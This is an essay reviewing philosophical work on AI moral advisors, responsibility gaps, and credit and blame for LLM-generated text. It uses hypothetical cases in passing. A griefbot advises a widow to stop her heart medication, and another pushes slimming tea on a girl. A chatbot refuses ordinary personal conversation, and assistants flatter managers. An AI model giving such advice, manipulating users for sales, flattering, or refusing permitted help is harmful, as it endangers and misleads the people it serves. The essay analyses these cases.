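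The comparison has a weakness, because a child invents everything an imaginary friend says, while a robot produces its own responses. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge the difference and expect children to notice a robot's limits eventually, which would stop them from becoming too absorbed. That was a reasonable expectation in 2022, but children would find it much harder to reach the limits of a robot that runs on a current language model.

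### An AI that tells you what you value

Adults also need to practise moral judgment, and they may get less practice if they can ask a machine what to do. Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The artificial moral advisor*, proposed an AI system that would advise users by applying their own principles more consistently and with less bias than they could. Together with Voinea and others, they later argued in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) that such advisors wrongly treat a person's values as fixed, when experience and choices keep changing them. People also can't always state their values by looking inward. They often have to infer them from what they have done, and a close friend may notice the pattern first.

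Their alternative is a hypothetical personalized LLM called iSAGE, short for "individualized System for Applied Guidance in Ethics". The user would choose the training data, which might include reflections on ethical questions, social media posts, conversations about dilemmas and records of behaviour. Fine-tuned on this material, the model would look for patterns in the user's past choices and for changes over time. If the user asked for advice, it might reply that someone who made those choices seems to put one value above another, and so would probably choose a certain option now. It would also give its reasons and level of confidence, so the user could disagree.

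Giubilini and colleagues give the example of Alex, who cares about family but has taken a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often, and suggests scheduling video calls. It also tells her that over the past year her career has become more important to her than her family. Alex can then decide whether she wants to become someone who puts career before family.

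These two messages are hard to reconcile. If Alex is failing to live up to her family values, she still holds them, but if her values have changed, there may be no failure. The calendar fits either reading, as well as a third, in which she cares about her family as much as ever and needs the money. The system would have to ask her which is true. If it told her that her priorities had changed, she might believe it and act accordingly. That would be an example of the self-fulfilling prophecy that Giubilini and colleagues mention as a possible objection.

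They also concede that an environmentalist who learns how far she falls short might give up on the cause, and that users might concentrate on the parts of their character that a computer can measure. Training the model requires very sensitive data, so they suggest running it on the user's own device. They acknowledge that nobody has tested LLMs for this purpose. Simulated people tend to fall back on demographic stereotypes, which would be a particular problem here because Alex wants to know what she values, not what people like her usually value.

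### Advice that leaves people better at judging

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) ask what an artificial moral advisor must be like to improve its users morally. By moral improvement they mean better motives, so someone who does the right thing only because a machine said so hasn't improved. They also worry about moral deskilling, the loss of moral abilities through lack of use. Drivers who always rely on GPS get worse at finding their way, and people who always rely on a moral advisor might similarly struggle to make moral choices without it.

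Landes and colleagues' solution depends on a distinction between deference and inspiration. Sonja defers to Rahij if she takes his word that it is raining. If he instead points at the window and she sees the rain for herself, he inspires her belief. They call an advisor that is meant to be taken at its word an authority machine, and one that helps users work things out an inspiration machine.

An authority machine might tell a diner to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak, while an inspiration machine might ask why someone would choose the pizza.

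They give three reasons not to defer on moral questions. First, someone who defers may know that stealing from a friend is wrong without understanding why, and will then struggle with unfamiliar cases. Second, people owe it to their community to use their own judgment, since a community in which everyone defers can't catch its authorities' mistakes. Third, virtue takes practice, which people miss when they defer.

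The wording of the advice matters less than how the user treats it. A diner can take a pointed question as an order, or a plain statement as something to think about. Designers therefore have to make the advisor credible enough that people consider its output, but not so credible that they stop thinking. Landes and colleagues admit that this goes against the usual practice of building assistants to make life easier.

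The two proposals are compatible, as Landes and colleagues say. They classify iSAGE as an inspiration machine, alongside a "Socratic" advisor that questions the user's reasoning. But some of their criticisms of Giubilini and Savulescu's earlier advisor also apply to iSAGE. They object that people already trust their own values too much and will readily defer to a machine that works from those values. iSAGE works from the user's values too, and is supposed to identify them better than the user does. Predicting what "someone like you" would decide invites deference. Showing its evidence and prompting the user to respond would reduce that danger.

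Self-knowledge also need not make someone morally better. A selfish man could learn from iSAGE that he is selfish and be content with that. The system might help someone who already wants to be better, or who is troubled by the gap between their ideals and their conduct, but it needs something like the Socratic advisor to challenge the ideals themselves.

### Simulating a life before choosing it

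Giubilini and colleagues speculated that iSAGE might be extended to forecast how a person's values would change after a major life event. Register and colleagues develop this idea into the "digital life model". Nobody has built one, and their paper doesn't include a technical design.

They designed it for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative choices, which lead to experiences that people can't fully imagine beforehand and that may change their deepest values. Becoming a parent is a standard example. The usual advice to choose the option with the highest expected value is hard to apply to these choices, because a person may value different things before and after making one.

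A digital life model would have three parts. An AI SIM would represent the person's psychology. A world model would combine general knowledge, such as how people tend to change after having children, with the person's own circumstances. A forecasting step would run the two together many times, with simulated events changing the AI SIM and its responses changing the simulated world. The system would group the resulting lives into a few typical futures, give each a rough likelihood, and describe it in the voice of the person who might live it.

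Suppose a 34-year-old violinist is deciding whether to have a child. She can look up statistics on how satisfied new parents are on average, but the average may not apply to her (the problem of applicability). A digital life model would simulate her possible futures using her finances, relationship, temperament and attachment to her work. If she performed less but was content with her life in 240 of 400 simulated futures with a child, the model might report a likelihood of around 60% for that outcome.

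It would be hard to tell whether that figure was any good. Register and colleagues compare it to a weather forecast, which people judge over many days rather than one. But the violinist can have a first child only once, so researchers would have to follow many users for years and check whether about 60% of those given that figure turned out as predicted. A model that gave everyone the population average could pass this test, so developers would also have to show that the personal data improved the forecasts. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, hundreds of personal answers added very little to basic demographic facts.

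The violinist's second difficulty is that statistics and other parents' stories describe parenthood from the outside. Register and colleagues call this the problem of third-personal format. Paul thinks an authentic choice requires some grasp of what the outcome would be like for the person choosing. The model would therefore write as the violinist's future self, perhaps comparing a newborn's first weeks to an exhausting concert tour she remembers. Register and colleagues concede that this isn't the experience itself, and claim only that it may be better than unaided imagination. But a language model's information about parenthood comes from what other parents have written, so much of what she reads would be their testimony rewritten in the first person.

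The remaining problem is self-alienation. The violinist might learn that she would be happy as a mother because she would no longer care much about music, and it is unclear whether that gives her a reason to have a child now. Register and colleagues compare joining a cult, where the prospect of becoming a happy member is no reason to join if one rejects the cult's values. By contrast, they suggest that for a person with treatment-resistant depression, the benefits of a carefully controlled psychedelic experience may outweigh the risk. The difference depends on whether the present self can see the new values as a development of who they are or only as a break. Vivid accounts from her possible future selves might help the violinist decide how she sees her own change in values.

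They might also make the decision for her. Register and colleagues cite research suggesting that imagining a future self can make that self feel closer and easier to endorse. If so, a well-written account of life in a cult could make the cult seem more acceptable. The method therefore can't be a neutral test of whether someone endorses a change, though showing several conflicting futures with equal care would help.

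Register and colleagues concede that the forecasts have several limits. Small differences can lead to very different lives, and no model could include every important cause, such as an undetected risk of schizophrenia. People may also conform to a prediction or rebel against it. Choosing a partner is especially hard to forecast because the result depends on two people, so Register and colleagues would use the model for that choice only to identify possible sources of strain.

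Other concerns apply even if the forecasts are fairly good. Users might treat a likely future as their fate. Training data could favour conventional lives, with a steady career and a traditional family, and steer people towards them. The system would need extremely private information and a lot of computing power. A company could use it to push people towards choices that suit the company, which would make it a hostile scaffold for the biggest decisions in their lives. Register and colleagues expect large companies to be the most likely developers unless others organise to support open-source and local versions. They recommend starting with decisions about careers and education, where the data is easier to handle and the risks are more manageable.

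## Who is responsible for what an AI system says or does?

Suppose a griefbot tells a widow, in her husband's voice, to stop taking her heart medication. She follows the advice and has a heart attack. People normally blame someone for a harm only if that person knew what they were doing and could have done otherwise. But nobody at the company that made the griefbot wrote or expected the advice, and the widow had only asked why she felt so tired.

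In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem the responsibility gap. A system that learns from data may do things that its makers did not foresee or control, and its users usually know even less about how it works. The problem of "many hands" adds to the difficulty, because so many people design, train, regulate and use an AI system that it can be hard to say whose contribution caused the harm.

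### Practical wisdom and the problem of context

In *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI*, Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues (2021) look for an answer in Aristotle. They reject the idea that developers could make a system responsible by programming it with a moral theory such as Kant's or utilitarianism, because the rules of such a theory can conflict and people disagree about what is right. In a survey about whom self-driving cars should save, for example, people in a "Southern" group of countries favoured saving the young more strongly than people in an "Eastern" group did. People also tend to want machines to maximise the general good, except when their own lives are at stake.

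Aristotle distinguished virtues of character, such as courage, from intellectual virtues, which the paper calls "dianoetic". Constantinescu and colleagues think a machine-learning system might have, to a limited degree, the intellectual virtues that come from study. But practical wisdom takes practice, and virtues of character depend on it and also grow out of natural desires, which an AI system lacks. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that such a system can't be morally responsible.

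The paper's title includes the phrase "the hard problem of context", which the text never defines. The phrase seems to mean that no set of rules can settle in advance which features of a situation matter, and that a system without practical wisdom can't work this out for itself.

Responsibility therefore stays with people, and Constantinescu and colleagues focus on those who build AI. They want developers to have ethical advice throughout a project, and training that uses stories and thought experiments to exercise moral imagination. They cite research suggesting that codes of ethics don't affect software engineers' decisions. They also warn against blaming individual developers for their companies' culture, since it is very hard to become virtuous in an immoral environment.

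This is a reasonable plan for making harm less likely, though Constantinescu and colleagues offer no evidence that the training works better than the codes. It does less to close the responsibility gap. They admit that nobody can guarantee a system will always make ethical decisions, however virtuous its developers are, but reply that people should compare the proposal with the available alternatives, not with perfection. That is a good defence of a policy, but it leaves open who is to blame if careful, well-trained developers build a griefbot that gives the widow dangerous advice. On Aristotle's view, ignorance excuses a person who could not reasonably have avoided it.

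### Four conditions for moral responsibility

The same four philosophers set out a more precise account a year later. In *Blame It on the AI?*, Constantinescu, Vică and colleagues (2022) start from Aristotle's discussion of excuses. A sailor isn't to blame for where the wind blows the ship. Someone who hands a thirsty person a drink, not knowing that it is poisoned, also has an excuse, provided they regret the result. So may someone who does wrong because a tyrant threatens to kill their family. Aristotle added that responsible agents must be able to deliberate, which he thought children and animals can't do. From this, Constantinescu and colleagues derive four conditions:

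1. **Causation:** the agent brings about the outcome through an action, or a failure to act, that it started and controlled.
2. **Freedom:** the agent acts on its own will and intention, without physical or psychological coercion.
3. **Knowledge:** the agent knows the relevant details of the situation.
4. **Deliberation:** the agent can judge the moral significance of acting or not acting, relative to a purpose.

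Anything that meets the causation and freedom conditions is an agent, and anything that also meets the other two is a moral agent. The conditions come in degrees, so someone who only partly meets them may be only partly responsible.

Constantinescu and colleagues apply this test to a phone app based on the proposal in *The artificial moral advisor*. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, a man called Zack is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do nothing, he will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Zack is a utilitarian who has always put others first, but he left no instructions, so his son Adam has to decide. Adam enters his own moral preferences into the app and follows its advice. Suppose the advice is to let Zack die.

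The app fails the causation condition because it was only an instrument. Adam chose to consult it, set the purpose and gave the doctors their answer. It fails the freedom condition because its training data and Adam's stated preferences limit what it can recommend. Constantinescu and colleagues compare it to a voter who faces a death threat, rather than one who has read an article praising a candidate. The comparison is imperfect because the threatened voter has a will that the threat overrides. It would be simpler to say that the app has no will.

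The app also fails the knowledge condition, because it depends on what Adam tells it and so may lack important information about Zack's life. A human adviser could draw on their own experience to ask the right questions. Finally, the app fails the deliberation condition because it lacks the experience and practical wisdom that moral deliberation requires.

Since the app meets none of the conditions, they conclude that responsibility always lies with humans, so Adam can't pass any of it to the app. If he uses the app well, he may even become more responsible, because he will know more and will have thought harder. He then deserves more blame for a bad decision and more praise for a good one. This is possible because one person's responsibility can increase without reducing anyone else's.

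If Adam obeys the app without thinking, he might excuse himself by saying that he didn't understand the decision. The best reply draws on a distinction that Constantinescu and colleagues mention in a footnote, between ignorance that excuses and ignorance that is the person's own fault, such as a drunk's. Adam is more like the drunk, because he could have thought about the question and chose not to. Uszkai, Voinea and Gibea (2021) had already made a similar argument about business in *Responsibility Attribution Problems in Companies*, that managers shouldn't use moral advisors to offload responsibility for their decisions. Landes and colleagues later tried to solve the problem by designing advisors that make users think.

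The verdict that the app isn't morally responsible is convincing, but Constantinescu and colleagues judge the humans too quickly. They set aside how to divide responsibility among the humans, yet call users fully responsible. If the company had trained the app to favour cheaper treatment and hidden this from users, Adam would have a good excuse and the company would deserve most of the blame. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr agrees that AI can't be morally responsible, but worries more about companies. He argues that treating AI systems as moral agents helps their creators dodge responsibility.

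### Would a more capable system pass?

The app only gives advice, but people now also use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing software or making bookings with little supervision. Some of the reasons for judging that the app doesn't meet the criteria don't apply to these agents.

Greater capability helps most with the knowledge condition. An agent with access to Zack's emails and medical records wouldn't depend on Adam's summary, and it could ask him follow-up questions. It would still lack a personal history like a human adviser's, but Aristotle required only the knowledge an agent could reasonably be expected to have.

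Agents also come closer to meeting the causation condition. One reason the app can't be the cause of Zack's death is that Adam decides whether to follow its advice, but an agent may act before anyone has reviewed its plan. Constantinescu and colleagues could still say that a human set the agent's purpose, but that can't be enough to excuse the agent. If a boss tells an accountant to reduce the company's tax bill and she does it by fraud, she is responsible even though she didn't set the purpose.

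People who set goals for an AI system can also leave a lot undecided. In 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog described an experiment in which teams of AI agents wrote software that had to serve a business goal and a competing ethical one. One task was to build a news recommender that attracted as many views as possible while keeping misinformation low. Across 12 tasks, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. Humans had set both goals, but how the software balanced them depended on what the agents did.

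Greater capability does much less to help an AI meet the freedom condition. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, describes two copies of the model Claude, one prompted to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. A more capable copy might find a cheaper flight, but the destination would still come from the prompt. People's goals are also shaped by an upbringing they didn't choose, so the origin of a goal can't alone determine whether an agent is free. It matters more whether the agent can question its goals and endorse or reject them for itself.

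The deliberation condition requires an agent to be able to give moral reasons for a decision, which language models can already do, and to have practical wisdom, which on the 2021 account guides desires the agent already has. A model could give excellent reasons for letting Zack die without caring whether he lives. If caring is necessary, a model can't meet the condition just by reasoning better.

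The philosopher Christian List defends a rival view in *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021). According to Constantinescu and colleagues, he argues that AI systems that need little or no human input should count as "new loci of agency". They reply in a footnote that even highly autonomous systems would fail their test. But they apply the test in detail only to an AI advisor, and the parts of their argument that depend on a user making the final decision don't apply to systems that act on their own.

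Their position is harder to defend when applied to companies. Much of Constantinescu's other work concerns corporate responsibility, and according to one of the abstracts on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, a corporation can bear moral responsibility in addition to its members. Yet a corporation has no natural desires of its own. Perhaps it can draw on the practical wisdom of the people who run it, which an AI system working alone could not do. That seems to me the best way to keep both views, but it means that an AI system closely supervised by wise people might also be morally responsible.

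In *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (abstract also on PhilPeople), Constantinescu has since argued that semi-autonomous avatars of real people create "proxy gaps", in which we can't hold anyone morally responsible for what an avatar does. This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 conclusion that responsibility always lies with humans. The widow's griefbot may be an example of a proxy gap. Her husband can't be responsible for words that a model produced after his death, even though they sounded like his. But the company chose to sell a bot that speaks with a husband's authority, and it could have foreseen that users would ask about their health, so it is at least responsible for failing to take precautions.

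These avatars are closely related to digital duplicates, so the topic would suit Voinea well. However, she did not co-author any of the avatar papers listed in Constantinescu's *Curriculum Vitae*, and the two papers on responsibility that she and Constantinescu wrote with Uszkai and Vică appeared before ChatGPT's release.

### Credit and blame for AI-generated text

In a 2023 paper, *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and 12 colleagues argued that someone who produces a useful text with an LLM deserves less credit than someone who wrote it unaided, because it took less skill and effort. But they argued that if the text is harmful, the user can still deserve full blame, because carelessness is enough for blame.

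*Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models*, the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, describes one result as an "achievement gap", in which useful work gets done but people get less satisfaction and recognition from it. The paper recommends that authors disclose their use of LLMs when they submit articles to journals.

This differs from the view in *Blame It on the AI?* that using AI can increase both praise and blame. The two views are compatible if the effect depends on what the AI does. Adam can take more credit when a moral advisor helps him think, but less when a chatbot writes his essay.

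In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested whether people assign credit and blame differently when a chatbot has learned from the user's own writing. Their preregistered experiment had 1,802 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had written the post without an LLM, generated it with a standard one such as ChatGPT, or generated it with one fine-tuned on Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

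The table shows how the average ratings differed between versions of the story. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Country | Credit: standard LLM compared with none | Credit: personalized compared with standard | Blame: standard LLM compared with none | Blame: personalized compared with standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | +14.3* | +11.4* | +1.8 |
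| United States | −24.7* | +17.6* | +5.5 | −2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | +5.1 | −3.1 | +5.3* |
| Singapore | no data | +17.6* | no data | +3.7 |

Earp and colleagues could compare using an LLM with using none in three countries. In all three, Robin got less credit with a standard LLM than with no LLM, but credit with a personalized LLM was not significantly lower. Personalization restored much of the lost credit in the UK, the US and Singapore. Some participants explained that the post was still based on Robin's own work. Blame changed less. One American said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

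China was a partial exception. Personalization did not significantly increase credit there, but it did increase blame, though not significantly once the researchers controlled for experience with LLMs and attitudes to technology. British participants were unusual in blaming Robin more for using either kind of LLM than for using none. Earp and colleagues suggest that people may suspect that a personalized model reproduces faults in the user's earlier work. This might explain the increased blame in China, but it can't explain why British participants also blamed Robin more for using a standard model.

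The results support the asymmetry because using a standard LLM substantially reduced the credit Robin received without significantly reducing the blame. Blame ratings were also higher than credit ratings, but this is weaker evidence, since they were higher even when Robin used no LLM, and the researchers caution that the two scales may not be comparable. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, by Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), reports that people saw even basic AI assistants as sharing responsibility with their users, and gave active assistants more credit than blame, while still regarding them as tools.

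The country comparisons warrant caution. A programming error spoiled the no-LLM groups in Singapore. The researchers also excluded about 30% of British and 28% of American participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check, but only about 10% of Chinese participants. They collected the data in mid-2023, when they still had to explain what ChatGPT was, so attitudes may have changed since.

The experiment also can't show how much credit Robin deserves. Robin puts no more effort into checking the post when the model is personalized, so the extra credit is fair only if earlier work counts towards new text that a machine generates from it. Whether it does is a philosophical question. Voinea did not co-write this study or the 2023 paper, so their conclusions shouldn't be attributed to her.

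### What an assistant's role requires

Two 2025 preprints that Voinea co-signed address responsibility less directly. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2025), which has more than 60 authors, argues that how an AI system should behave depends on the social role it fills. It describes four functions that relationships can serve: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. People expect different combinations of these from different relationships. For example, a parent should feed a hungry child without asking for payment, but a restaurant owner has no such duty to a customer.

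They give the example of a chatbot that refuses to talk to a lonely, depressed user about personal problems and suggests seeking help elsewhere. This would be sensible from a maths tutor but alarming from a mental health app. The theory describes what people expect and doesn't by itself establish what is right. Still, it helps explain why the griefbot that recommends slimming tea is so objectionable. The girl expects care from her mother, and the company uses that expectation to make a sale.

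*Evaluating Intra-firm LLM Alignment Strategies in Business Contexts*, by Broestl, Lange and colleagues (2025), concerns the AI assistants that companies give their staff. Voinea is one of its four equal lead authors. She and her colleagues argue that every assistant has a "perspective", a tendency to answer in line with certain social, political or ethical views, which comes mainly from its training data and its developer's choices. They conclude that companies should choose this perspective deliberately, because employees often trust automated systems too much, which can let it gradually influence how a whole company makes decisions.

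They describe three kinds of assistant. A supportive assistant promotes the company's mission and values, but may flatter managers and discourage dissent. An adversarial assistant challenges plans, for instance by pointing out that a rushed product launch endangers users' privacy. But employees may let it raise objections they should learn to raise themselves. A diverse assistant presents several points of view. Asked about a budget, it might set out the cases for shareholders, staff, customers and the environment. This could overwhelm managers, who might then blame the complexity of the options for a bad decision.

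*Blame It on the AI?* implies that this would be a poor excuse, because seeing four sides of a question makes a manager better informed and so more responsible.

Broestl and colleagues think supportive assistants suit established companies with strong ethical governance, adversarial ones suit companies seeking growth and change, and diverse ones suit high-stakes decisions where values conflict. They haven't tested this advice, and it depends on companies judging themselves accurately. A badly run company may be the most likely to think its governance is strong enough for an assistant that agrees with it. Many companies also have little choice, because they buy an assistant whose perspective the developer has already shaped and may not have examined. The developer should then bear more of the responsibility for the assistant's influence, though the company still decides whether to use it.
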